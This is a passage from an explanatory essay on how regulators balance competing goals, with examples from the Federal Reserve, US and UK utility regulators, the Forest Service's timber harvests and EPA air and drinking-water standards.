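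Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, repeated this kind of analysis using only the information officials had at the time, and found that the Fed responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after 1979. Its mistake in the 1970s may therefore have been to misjudge the economy, as it later did in 2021. The change in the committee's discussions suggests that its priorities shifted as well, but Orphanides's result means that high inflation alone is poor evidence that a central bank gives low priority to stable prices.

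The Fed has also revised its interpretation of the mandate, in two ways that favoured jobs. In August 2020, it announced that it would aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent over time, so a period below 2 percent could justify a period above it. It also promised to respond to "shortfalls" of employment below its maximum level, instead of deviations in either direction. In the loss function, unemployment below 4 percent would no longer count as a miss.

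Inflation soon rose far above 2 percent. Starting late, in March 2022, the Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. The Fed's target measure of inflation fell from about 7 percent in mid-2022 to below 3 percent by the end of 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. The Fed had accepted the risk of a recession, which suggests that it gave considerable weight to stable prices. But it never had to choose how much unemployment to tolerate, because the rate increases turned out to have so little effect on jobs.

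In August 2025, the Fed dropped both the averaging and the promise about shortfalls, making its strategy less tilted toward jobs. Its first decisions under the new strategy still favoured jobs. It cut its interest rate the next month because hiring had weakened, although inflation was still close to 3 percent, and made two more cuts by December.

The Federal Reserve's priority shifted again in 2026. In June, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, the committee left rates unchanged even though inflation was well above target (The Straits Times, *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review*, 2026). It did the same in July, this time with its members divided (CNA, *Warsh vows not to 'waver' on inflation*, 2026). In September it voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Warsh said the "predominant focus" was now on price stability (Federal Reserve,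 *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Inflation was about 3.6 percent and unemployment about 4.1 percent.

With these figures, almost any central bank would have concentrated on inflation. In the loss function, the inflation miss contributes 2.56 and the unemployment miss only 0.01 times w. If an extra point of unemployment still lowers inflation by half a point, a bank would want higher unemployment at any w below 8. Even a committee strongly concerned about jobs could therefore have made the September decision. The summer's delay is slightly better evidence of how the committee weighs its two goals, since unemployment was already low, but Warsh said most of the committee had wanted to wait for more data.

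In October the committee left rates unchanged. By then, inflation had been above target for close to six years, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript of Warsh's statement. Missing the target in the same direction for so long might mean that the Fed has given jobs more weight than its statements suggest, but it could also result from repeated shocks to prices and poor forecasts. The committee plans to devote one of its eight meetings in 2027 entirely to strategy, with no vote on interest rates.

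### Bank supervision and consumer protection

The Fed's other duties have no measure comparable to the monthly inflation figure. Besides supervising banks, it enforced the consumer protection rules that applied to them and wrote many of the rules on mortgage lending.

The Fed's attention to consumers was uneven. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* uses the annual reports of the Fed and two other US bank regulators, from the 1960s to 2006, to compare how often they examined banks for financial soundness and for compliance with consumer rules. The regulators first resisted their consumer duties and then accepted them in the 1970s. They dismantled some of this work during the deregulation and bank failures of the 1980s, rebuilt it briefly in the 1990s, and gradually gave it lower priority before the subprime mortgage crisis.

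In 1994, Congress gave the Fed the power to ban unfair mortgage practices, but the Fed did not issue broad rules under it until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The delay fits the prediction that an agency will neglect a goal far from its main mission. But Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed for most of that period, was openly sceptical of regulation, so the agency's leadership may explain the delay as much as its structure does. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* similarly attributes swings in agencies' priorities to politics, financial crises and each agency's history, and questions whether dividing duties between agencies was an important cause of failure.

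After the crisis, Congress debated whether the Fed should keep supervising banks as well as setting interest rates. In the 2010 debate, as Carrigan recounts, Fed chair Ben Bernanke and Volcker argued that the Fed's knowledge of banks made it the best supervisor of large ones. Defenders of keeping both duties together said that contact with banks helped the Fed decide on emergency loans as well as interest rates. Critics replied that the Fed's focus on interest rates left too little attention for supervision. One congressman pointed out that Fed officials working inside the investment bank Lehman Brothers had not stopped it from hiding its debts. The resulting Dodd-Frank Act left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chair responsible for it, so that one senior official would answer for the duty critics said the Fed had neglected.

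This did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as the Fed raised interest rates. The Fed both set interest rates and supervised the bank, so it should have been well placed to see this danger. Yet its own review found that its supervisors were slow to recognize the bank's weaknesses and to make it fix them. The failure weakens Bernanke and Volcker's claim that the Fed's knowledge of banks made it the best supervisor of large ones, although another agency might have done no better. It does not undermine the separate argument that supervision helps the Fed set interest rates, but it does suggest that useful information may not reach the people who need it, even when they work for the same institution as those who have it.

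According to *Central Bank Mandates and Monetary Policy Stances* (2024), Fed officials are less convinced than academics that pursuing financial stability interferes with the dual mandate. Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, said in 2014 that interest rates should serve as a "second line of defense" against financial instability. Using rates this way would give the Fed a third goal for its main tool, and a rate high enough to restrain risky lending could also put people out of work.

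A new body, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took over the consumer protection duties of the Fed and several other agencies, because policymakers believed these regulators had neglected consumers in favour of their core work. Carrigan notes that the bureau's budget exceeded $350 million little more than a year after it was created. The bureau is formally part of the Fed and draws its money from the Fed's income, but the Fed's governors have no say over its rules, enforcement or budget.

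Consumer protection no longer competed with monetary policy for attention after it moved from the Fed to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it remained exposed to politics. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, an appointee of President Trump, ordered staff to stop most of their work, and in July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. Opponents of consumer regulation could weaken the bureau without affecting interest rates or bank supervision, which would have been harder when the Fed handled all three.

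## How do utility commissions weigh price, reliability, safety and climate?

Utility commissions set the prices that customers pay for electricity, gas or water, and most are also responsible for the safety and reliability of the supply. Customers usually can't escape a high price or a dangerous network by switching companies, because only one set of pipes and wires serves them. Central banks can sometimes serve both of their goals with one decision, but commissions rarely can, because safer pipes, spare power stations and cleaner electricity usually raise customers' bills.

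Price is also the easiest of these goals to measure. Every customer sees it on a monthly bill, while neglect of a pipeline may go unnoticed for decades.

### How a rate case works

US commissions set prices in a legal proceeding called a rate case. The utility begins by asking for a total yearly income:

R = E + D + T + r × B

R is the income the utility needs. E is its running costs, such as wages, repairs and tree trimming, and T is its taxes. B is the value of the pipes, wires and other equipment that customers have not yet paid off. D is the part of that equipment's cost that customers pay off this year, and r is the yearly return the commission lets investors earn on the rest.

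Commission staff, consumer advocates, large customers and environmental groups can all challenge the request. Unless the parties settle, a judge who works for the commission holds hearings and drafts a decision. The commissioners then vote on that draft or the settlement. The average price is the approved income divided by expected sales.

Commissions consider safety and reliability mainly through the utility's forecasts of repairs (E) and new equipment (B). Legislatures often set climate policy earlier by ordering utilities to buy renewable power, and commissions then pass the cost on to customers. Price comes up at every step, since anyone who disputes a cost is arguing for a lower bill.

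The final order must be "just and reasonable". In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts should judge an order by its total effect, not by the method used to reach it. The Court described setting rates as balancing the interests of investors and consumers. The ruling concerned a federal commission, but it has shaped state rate cases too. It gives commissions wide freedom over how much safety to pay for, and gives courts little reason to step in if the amount is too small.

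### What a safety investment adds to bills

In an example with invented numbers, a utility with 5 million customers wants to spend $1 billion replacing old gas pipes. The pipes will last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 7.5 percent. Ignoring taxes, customers pay $25 million toward the pipes in the first year and $75 million in returns to investors. That adds $20 to each customer's bills that year. The returns shrink as customers pay off the pipes, but over 40 years the project costs them about $2.5 billion.

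Suppose an explosion would do $5 billion of harm. If the new pipes cut the yearly chance of one by 4 percentage points, they are worth $200 million a year, twice their first-year cost. If they cut it by 1 point, they are worth $50 million a year, half their first-year cost. The commission can calculate the $20 exactly, but it has to estimate the risk, largely from the utility's own records.

The utility could instead spend $100 million on inspections this year. Customers would again pay $20 each, but investors would earn no return on the money, so utilities have a reason to prefer new equipment to upkeep. A utility that spends less on inspections than it forecast can also keep the difference until the next rate case. To prevent this, some commissions use a "one-way balancing account", which requires the utility to return unspent money to customers.

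### The San Bruno explosion

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California. On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, blamed PG&E for installing a badly welded pipe in 1956 and never finding the flaw.

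The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) also lists two failures by the commission as contributing causes. In 1961 the commission began requiring pressure tests for new pipelines but exempted existing ones, as federal regulators did in 1970. A test would probably have exposed the bad weld. When the commission audited PG&E's pipeline safety programme in 2005 and 2010, it missed nearly all the problems that investigators later found, many of them easy to detect.

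The exemptions may have protected gas supplies as much as they kept prices low. Before the 1970 decision, another federal agency warned that thousands of miles of older pipeline could not meet the proposed standard at their existing pressure.

There is little evidence that the commission refused to pay for safety. PG&E told the Independent Review Panel (2011), which the commission set up after the explosion, that it had received about 98 percent of the money it requested for complying with safety rules. That figure doesn't show that safety spending was adequate, because PG&E could have asked for too little. The commission's executive director said that rate cases included very little discussion of safety. The panel's consultants interviewed other parties to the cases and found that none had checked whether PG&E's safety programmes were adequate or followed up on which of the 100 riskiest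 pipeline segments it had repaired.

The commission did lack inspectors. It had 18 gas safety posts, two of them vacant, to oversee about 11,000 miles of transmission pipeline and more than 3,200 small gas systems, mostly in mobile home parks. State law required an inspection of each small system at least every five years. In 2008, inspectors spent 43 percent of their inspection days on these systems and 17 percent on transmission pipelines. Staff told the panel they would have preferred to spend more time on the big pipelines. One safety task took time from another because the law set a quota for visits to mobile home parks but none for examining how PG&E managed its risks.

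In May 2010 the commission's auditors noticed that PG&E was making exceptions to its own safety plan and seemed to be putting too few resources into checking its pipelines. They did not present these findings to PG&E until late October, seven weeks after the explosion, and blamed their workload for the delay. The commission got most of its money from a fee on customers' bills, but it could not simply raise the fee and hire more people because the governor's finance director controlled its budget.

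Still, the commission's own priorities made the problem worse. Its staff could fine utilities for billing errors, but not large gas companies for safety violations. California's State Fire Marshal, who oversees oil pipelines under the same safety mandate, could impose penalties of up to $500,000. Ambitious employees at the commission, which was then best known for initiatives on climate, renewable energy and telecommunications, went into policy work. The commissioners admitted to the panel that they did not focus on safety unless someone brought them a problem.

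This evidence suggests that the commission neglected safety mainly because it had too few inspectors and too little information, not because it was determined to keep bills low. But it might have had more inspectors and information if its leaders had cared as much about safety as about prices and climate policy.

### Wildfires and a separate safety office

On November 8, 2018, a worn hook broke on a tower carrying a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The sparks started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later and in 2020 pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The commission's investigators concluded that PG&E had not sent anyone up the tower to inspect it since at least 2001.

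The state legislature moved the commission's wildfire safety division into a new Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety on July 1, 2021. The office reviews each utility's plan for preventing fires, while the commission still sets prices and enforces other safety rules.

The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) criticized both bodies. In June 2020 the division, then still part of the commission, conditionally approved a PG&E plan that did not identify where tree trimming was most needed. A court-appointed monitor found that PG&E had done some of its trimming in relatively safe areas instead of the most dangerous ones. In 2021 the reviewers began refusing to approve a plan until the utility fixed critical problems. But the new office's 2022 guidelines still did not require utilities to specify where they would work.

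The California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses* records that the office disagreed with the auditor and was still replying in March 2024 that its process already made utilities concentrate on the right places. Giving the work to a body with no responsibility for prices did not, at least at first, guarantee strict reviews. Under the law, the office also could not deny a utility a safety certificate for failing to carry out an earlier plan.

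The commission skipped audits in several areas with a high fire threat and did not use its power to penalize the violations its audits found. Yet it imposed penalties on PG&E of $1.6 billion for San Bruno and about $2 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. Officials who punish disasters but not the violations that precede them are responding to harm the public can see.

### What customers paid for fire safety

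Utilities had nearly 40,000 miles of bare power line in high-threat areas in 2021. They strengthened 1,540 miles of line in 2020. At that pace, strengthening all the bare line in high-threat areas would take 26 years, even if they worked nowhere else.

The Public Advocates Office (2026), the consumer advocate within the commission, calculates that average residential rates at the three largest utilities still rose by 69 to 101 percent from January 2016 to June 2026. It puts wildfire costs first among the causes. These costs include compensation for past fires as well as prevention, so part of the increase pays for damage caused by earlier neglect. According to Insurance Journal's *California Utility Bills Are 20% Higher Due to Wildfires* (2026), wildfire charges make up 17 percent of monthly charges at Southern California Edison and 14 percent at San Diego Gas & Electric.

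Pressure on bills at PG&E has recently eased. Huang and Quiroz (2026) found that the utility's average rate rose about 49 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2024, then fell 16 percent by 2026, which still left it about 25 percent above the 2019 level (*Evaluating the Drivers of PG&E Electricity Rate Growth*).

The commission considers price when it decides what safety work to approve. In 2023 PG&E wanted to bury about 2,000 miles of power line over four years. The commission approved 1,230 miles and told PG&E to put insulated covers on another 778 miles, which costs much less. The cheaper method can prevent more fires for the same money. Suppose burying a line costs $3 million a mile and removes 98 percent of its fire risk, while covering it costs $800,000 a mile and removes 65 percent. With $3 billion, a utility could bury 1,000 miles or cover 3,750. If all the lines were equally dangerous,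 covering would remove about two and a half times as much risk as burying.

PG&E has since applied to bury 5,000 miles of power lines over ten years, as Claims Journal's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan to Underground 5,000 Miles of Power Lines* (2026) reports. The safety office reviews the plan first, and the commission then decides how much customers should pay. This lets the safety office judge the safety case without worrying about bills, but the commission can still reject the project because of its cost.

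Safety spending also depends on investors, who pay for new equipment before customers repay them. PG&E's shares fell 20 percent after the legislature declined to shield utilities from wildfire liability (DiGangi 2026, *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session*). The company then postponed about $2 billion of investment planned for 2027 (Vacar and Rasmus 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). Holding a utility liable for its fires gives it a reason to prevent them, but can also make it harder to raise money for prevention.

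Higher bills have made the commission less generous toward some climate policies. The Public Advocates Office lists incentives for rooftop solar as the third main cause of rising rates. In December 2022 the commission cut what new solar households earn for their surplus power by about 75 percent, arguing that other customers were bearing too much of the cost. Huang and Quiroz note that high rates also work against the state's climate goals by reducing the savings from switching to electric cars and heating.

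### The Texas winter storm

Texas is a clearer case of a commission accepting a known risk to hold down costs. The market its Public Utility Commission oversees mostly paid power stations for the electricity they sold, not for being ready in an emergency. Regulators expected very high prices during shortages to give owners enough reason to prepare. After a cold spell caused blackouts in February 2011, federal investigators recommended better protection against freezing, but Texas did not require it.

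In February 2021 a much worse storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Frozen equipment was the leading cause of power station failures, followed by shortages of fuel, mostly natural gas.

The commission held the wholesale price at its limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 100-megawatt station running for three days would have earned about $65 million, which should have given owners a strong reason to prepare. But they may have thought such a storm unlikely, and owners of gas-fired stations had little control over their fuel supply. Most of the harm from a blackout also fell on others.

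In June 2021, Texas required winter protection, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The grid operator got through the storms of December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering blackouts. Those storms put less strain on the system, so the lack of blackouts is only modest evidence that the new rules worked.

The 2011 blackouts had shown the commission the danger, whereas California's commission might have been able to claim ignorance before San Bruno. The commission relied on high prices to provide reliability, which kept ordinary bills down and avoided the cost of inspections.

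### Ofwat and sewage

Ofwat sets water and sewerage bills in England and Wales every five years. It must protect consumers, make sure efficient companies can finance their work, and promote the long-term resilience of the system. In England, Ofwat controls most of the money for preventing sewage spills, while the Environment Agency enforces the rules against them.

For 2020 to 2025, Ofwat told companies to cut average bills by about 12 percent before inflation. In 2023 storm overflows, which release untreated sewage when pipes are too full, discharged into English waters for about 3.6 million hours. In December 2024 Ofwat approved £104 billion of spending over five years and let average bills rise by 36 percent before inflation. This reversal suggests that years of low bills had postponed some necessary investment. But critics also blame the companies for paying dividends and taking on debt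 while their networks deteriorated, so Ofwat's concern for bills is only part of the explanation.

The government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system. His report of July 2025 recommended abolishing Ofwat and creating a single water regulator. He argued that Ofwat had relied too heavily on statistical comparisons between companies, and that the new regulator should employ supervisors and engineers who know each company well. The panel on San Bruno had similarly concluded that the regulator knew too little about the network whose spending it approved.

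Ministers agreed to abolish Ofwat. They plan to merge it with the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water work of Natural England and the Environment Agency, according to the Morning Star's *New water ‘super-regulator’ must retain specialist roles, Unison says*. The trade union Unison fears that environmental protection could weaken if some functions end up elsewhere.

Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee supports a more unified approach. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), it calls for a new regulatory framework by 2030. It also describes drinking water, which has its own specialist inspectorate, as one of the few parts of the system that works relatively well. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), it warns that supervisors who work closely with companies could be captured by them. Closer contact would give the regulator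 the information that Ofwat lacked, but might also make it more sympathetic to the companies.

Ofwat's replacement still needs an act of Parliament. On December 2, 2026, the opposition Liberal Democrats complained that the government had yet to introduce the bill it had promised by the end of the year (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). In the meantime, ministers have asked local leaders to set up eight regional councils to identify priorities for water (Hardy, 2026, *Regional water councils*). The councils could give the new regulator a clearer idea of what the public wants, or they could just add to the demands it has to reconcile.

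### Elected and appointed commissioners

Voters choose the utility commissioners in about ten US states, while governors or legislatures appoint them in the others. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that the method of selection should affect prices. People who vote for a governor also care about schools, taxes and crime, so a governor can appoint commissioners who favour the industry without losing many votes. Voters judge an elected commissioner on regulation alone, which gives the commissioner more reason to side with consumers.

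Besley and Coate compared long-run electricity prices for homes, shops and factories in 40 states that had kept the same method of selecting commissioners since the 1960s. They concluded, according to Besley's summary of the research, that elected commissioners favour consumers more than appointed ones do. Besley also cites a study of 1985 data that found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissioners. Other economists studied 49 states between 1970 and 1997 and found lower electricity rates under elected regulators, but some earlier work found no significant difference.

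None of the 40 states in Besley and Coate's comparison switched between appointing and electing commissioners, so it cannot show what happened to prices after a switch. States that elect commissioners may also differ from the others in ways that affect the cost of power.

The research also doesn't establish how electing commissioners affects safety. Elected commissioners could lower prices by allowing investors smaller profits, which wouldn't necessarily reduce safety. In the pipeline example, cutting the return from 7.5 to 7 percent would save each customer $1 in the first year for the same pipes. But the research on the 49 states found that elected regulators were less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers, and a utility that expects not to recover the cost of new safety work may put it off. Testing this would require comparing accidents, inspections and repairs as well as prices,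 and serious accidents are so rare that even 40 states might not have enough of them to compare.

Voters notice their bills. In November 2025, after a series of rate increases, Georgia's voters replaced two of the state's five utility commissioners by wide margins. Voters are unlikely to remove a commissioner over an uninspected pipeline unless it explodes.

### Data centres, household bills and reliability

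The growth of data centres has given commissions a new version of the same problem. New customers can lower everyone's price by helping to pay for the existing network, or raise it if serving them requires expensive new equipment.

Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $5 billion and sells 50 billion kilowatt-hours, so its average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres then buy another 10 billion kilowatt-hours.

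| Added yearly cost of serving data centres | New average price |
|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 9.2 cents |
| $1 billion | 10 cents |
| $1.5 billion | 10.8 cents |

Even in the first case, households benefit only if the commission uses up-to-date sales figures. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of calculating prices from new costs and old, lower sales. In the example, dividing $5.5 billion by the old 50 billion kilowatt-hours would give a price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the utility would collect $1.1 billion more than it needed.

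Many states have responded with special rates for very large customers. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. This protects households from paying for power lines built for a project that shrinks or closes. Such rates work best for local equipment. It is much harder to decide who should pay for regional upgrades that benefit many customers, according to an expert interviewed in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026).

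California has applied the same idea to safety. Laws the governor signed in September 2026 are meant to make data centres pay a larger share of the costs of wildfire prevention and liability, according to Lawrence (2026), in *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*. Households would then pay a smaller share without any cut in spending on fire safety.

Texas has been more accommodating. According to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), the state's commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. Such a fee discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may never build, so dropping it could make a reliable supply harder to plan. But a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new customers in an emergency before resorting to wider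 blackouts. Pennsylvania's commission is also considering cut-offs, along with changes to utilities' returns (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*). Cutting off data centres during shortages protects households' supply without the expense of building power stations that would run for only a few hours a year.

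## How do environmental and land agencies choose among their goals?

Land agencies have no common measure for timber, wildlife and scenery, whereas a utility commission can express most of its choices as an amount on a customer's bill. Land agencies' priorities therefore depend heavily on habit, on who pays and on who gives the orders. The US Forest Service favored timber for decades, although the law it worked under gave no use priority. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works under many laws, some of which forbid it to consider cost while others require it to compare costs with benefits.

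### Timber in the national forests

A law of 1897 gave the national forests two main purposes, protecting water supplies and providing timber. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 added other purposes. The Forest Service hesitated at first but, according to Biber, came to support the bill because it gave the agency more discretion. *Congressional Self-Interest, Bureaucratic Self-Interest, and U.S. Environmental Policy Implementation* (Lyons 2000) describes that discretion as almost unlimited. Soon after the law passed, the head of the Forest Service reassured timber executives that high timber production was still a primary goal.

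The harvest figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands* (2020). A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.

| Period | Yearly harvest (billion board feet) |
|---|---|
| Early 1940s | 1 to 3 |
| Peak years of the 1960s and 1970s | More than 10 |
| Peak years from the early 1980s to the early 1990s | More than 12 |
| 2003 to 2019 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

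Biber attributes the long rise in part to how easy timber is to measure. The Forest Service judged its field staff partly by whether they met timber quotas. Until 2000, its planning rules required specific figures for timber but set much vaguer standards for most other uses.

In the 1950s more than 90 percent of the agency's professional staff were foresters, whose training also taught them to manage land for timber. The agency filled its senior posts from within, so its leaders had spent decades in that culture. Some of the computer models it used for planning in the 1970s and 1980s required a minimum amount of timber whatever the effect on other resources.

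Timber also brought in money. Since 1908 counties had received a quarter of national forest receipts for schools and roads, and the Forest Service kept part of the income from sales for its own work. A timber sale therefore helped the county, the local mill and the agency's budget, while protecting an owl's habitat helped none of them.

In the 1970s, biologists began to warn that logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest threatened the northern spotted owl. The Forest Service was slow to investigate. Biber quotes a historian of the dispute who concluded that the agency's officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more". In 1991 congressional auditors found that the agency had usually failed to do the wildlife monitoring it had promised in its own plans.

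### Whether Congress paid for this result

A simpler explanation is that the Forest Service cut so much timber because Congress funded it to do so. Many members of the subcommittees that set its budget came from timber districts, and the subcommittees' reports sometimes specified how much timber to cut. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Congress favoured timber sales over the agency's other programmes, and President Reagan's appointees pushed for still more.

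Biber replies that a committee doesn't represent Congress as a whole. Members can amend a spending bill on the floor but not the committee report that contains the timber quota, and Congress never removed wildlife or recreation from the law. This reply doesn't work for 1989, when Congress passed a spending law that itself set the amount of timber to offer for sale in Oregon and Washington.

Staff surveys also somewhat support the funding explanation. In the early 1980s, employees generally favoured timber over environmental protection. By about 1990, many thought the agency should concentrate on wildlife and recreation, but they reported that timber still came first. Harvests stayed high while opinions changed, so by then orders and rewards probably mattered more than training.

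But funding doesn't explain everything. The Forest Service had been trying to raise its harvest since the 1920s, long before the pressure of the Reagan years, and the demand for more timber didn't require it to remain ignorant about owls. When the agency asked for much more money for wildlife in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Congress approved large increases. Earlier wildlife budgets may therefore have been small partly because the agency had asked for so little, although by the time of the increases lawsuits were putting pressure on both the agency and Congress. Biber's account seems to explain the agency's failure to find out how the harvest was affecting wildlife better than funding does, but funding seems the better explanation for the size of the 1980s harvest.

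### What ended timber's dominance

Lawsuits by environmental groups led the government to list the owl as a threatened species in 1990 and a federal judge to block a wide range of logging in its habitat in 1991. The judge relied on one of the Forest Service's own regulations, which required it to maintain "viable" populations of native animals. That regulation was based on a 1976 law that required the agency to protect the diversity of plants and animals. The 1960 law would have given the judge much less to enforce, because it set no minimum for any use.

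Clear-cutting in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest fell from 81,499 acres in 1989 to five in 2013, according to the forestry blog post *Not Your Father's Forest Service* (2014). The lawsuits were probably only one cause. The Congressional Research Service also lists weaker demand, volatile prices and the poorer timber left after decades of heavy cutting, and it considers the effect of each factor unsettled. The Forest Service had also begun hiring from more professions, which changed attitudes within the agency.

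The change hurt some towns financially. Tyler Freres, whose family has run an Oregon sawmill since 1922, told Fox News that federal agencies had once offered 200 million board feet of timber a year in the Santiam Canyon but now offered 1 million.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the government to expand timber production. Heller (2025) reported in *Trump’s timber production goals fall short* that the national forests' harvest nonetheless fell from 2.66 billion board feet in fiscal 2024 to 2.52 billion in fiscal 2025. Harvests respond slowly to such an order because buyers usually have several years to cut the timber they have bought, but sales were also roughly flat.

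A separate order the month before had told agencies to prepare for large staff cuts, and the Forest Service lost about 20 percent of its workforce in 2025. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the staff losses would make higher timber targets hard to reach. Lawsuits were a smaller obstacle than the owl dispute might suggest. GAO's *Forest Service* (2026) calculates that only about 4 percent of timber projects went to court between 2015 and 2024, although officials in some regions spend extra time on paperwork because they fear being sued.

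### Air standards that ignore cost

No single profession has dominated the EPA as foresters dominated the Forest Service. President Nixon assembled it in 1970 from parts of other agencies. For *The Internal Structure of EPA Rulemaking* (1991), McGarity interviewed more than 50 current and former officials and found that each profession had its own test of a good rule. Health scientists cared most about what pollution does to people. Engineers looked for the point at which removing another pound of pollution suddenly becomes much more expensive. Economists wanted the benefits to exceed the costs. The law behind a rule largely determines which test decides the outcome.

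The EPA bases its limits for the most widespread air pollutants on health science. The Clean Air Act requires these national limits to be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting a limit when it sets one. The agency must find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. It must review each limit every five years.

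The companies and states that brought the case argued that a very strict limit could itself damage health by closing factories and making workers poorer. The Court accepted that this could happen but pointed out that Congress had dealt with cost elsewhere in the act, for example in the rules for new factories and cars. Cost can therefore affect how the country meets a limit, and sometimes how quickly, but not the limit itself. An article on the ruling in the magazine Resources asked how disproportionate a burden society was willing to bear for treating clean air as priceless.

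In 2024, the EPA lowered its limit on soot, or fine particles small enough to get deep into the lungs, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its scientific advisers had agreed unanimously that the old limit was too weak. Most of them favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favoured 10 to 11, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

The agency also projected that the new limit would bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 and prevent up to 4,500 early deaths (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win*). The law barred the agency from considering those dollar figures when it chose the limit, but they were so favourable that an agency free to weigh cost might well have chosen one just as strict.

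Politics still affects the decision when officials ignore cost. Scientists have not found a level of soot that is clearly harmless, so officials must judge how much risk is acceptable. In December 2020, during Trump's first term, the EPA kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter under the same law. Presidents can also bring cost back into a decision by delaying it. In 2011 President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered.

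### Limits that must justify their cost

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA first sets a health goal for each contaminant without regard to cost. It then identifies the strictest feasible limit, taking into account what large water systems can afford. Since 1996 it has also had to publish a finding on whether the benefits of that limit justify its costs. If they do not, it may choose a weaker limit that gives the greatest health benefit at a cost the benefits justify.

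The agency used this power in its 2001 rule on arsenic, which causes cancer. The health goal was zero and the feasible limit was 3 micrograms per litre. The existing limit, which dated from the 1940s, was 50. The EPA estimated the yearly costs and benefits of four possible limits:

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Cost ($ million) | Benefits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 66 to 75 |
| 10 | 180 | 140 to 198 |
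| 5 | 415 | 191 to 356 |
| 3 | 698 | 214 to 491 |

Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 would add $114 million a year in costs and $73 million to $122 million in benefits, so the benefits would come close to covering the costs. Lowering it from 10 to 5 would add $234 million in costs and at most $158 million in benefits. The EPA had proposed a limit of 5 in 2000 but settled on 10.

This method makes the trade-off visible, but the result depends on the dollar values officials choose. The EPA valued each avoided death at about $6.1 million. For the move from 10 to 5, benefits would have equalled costs if officials had valued the health benefits at 1.5 to 4.5 times as much. The table also omits illnesses the agency could not quantify, such as heart disease and diabetes. Applying economists' preference for benefits that exceed costs therefore still requires a judgement about what a life is worth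 and how to treat unmeasured harm.

In March 2001, two months after the EPA issued the arsenic rule, the new Bush administration suspended it and ordered further reviews of the science and the costs. The administration confirmed the limit of 10 parts per billion that October.

### New priorities under the same laws

In February 2025 the EPA's new head, Lee Zeldin, published five "pillars" to guide the agency's work. The first was clean air, land and water. The others were American energy dominance, faster permits, making the United States the world's AI capital, and bringing back auto jobs. Zeldin argued that the agency could both protect the environment and help the economy grow. Critics replied that Congress had created the EPA to control pollution and that other departments already promoted energy and industry.

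The pillars are a policy statement without legal force, so the EPA can't use them to set a weaker limit than a statute requires, but staff can learn from them what their leaders will reward. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing its main research office and that its workforce had fallen from about 16,200 in January to about 12,400. It said the reorganization would save money and tie its scientists' work more closely to its legal duties. Losing researchers could be especially damaging to air standards, because the law requires the EPA to base them on health science alone.

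The agency also changed how it counts benefits. In January 2026 it issued a rule on pollution from new gas turbines, which many data centres use for power, without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone. It said that earlier estimates had implied more precision than the science could support, and that it would still consider health effects and estimate the amount of pollution avoided. Health groups and former officials objected that companies' costs still appeared in dollars, so readers would treat the health benefits as worth nothing.

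In 2012 the EPA estimated that its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power stations would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could attribute to mercury were only $4 million to $6 million, but the equipment needed to meet the limits would also remove soot, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. If the agency had left out the value of reducing soot, the rule's estimated cost would have far exceeded its benefits.

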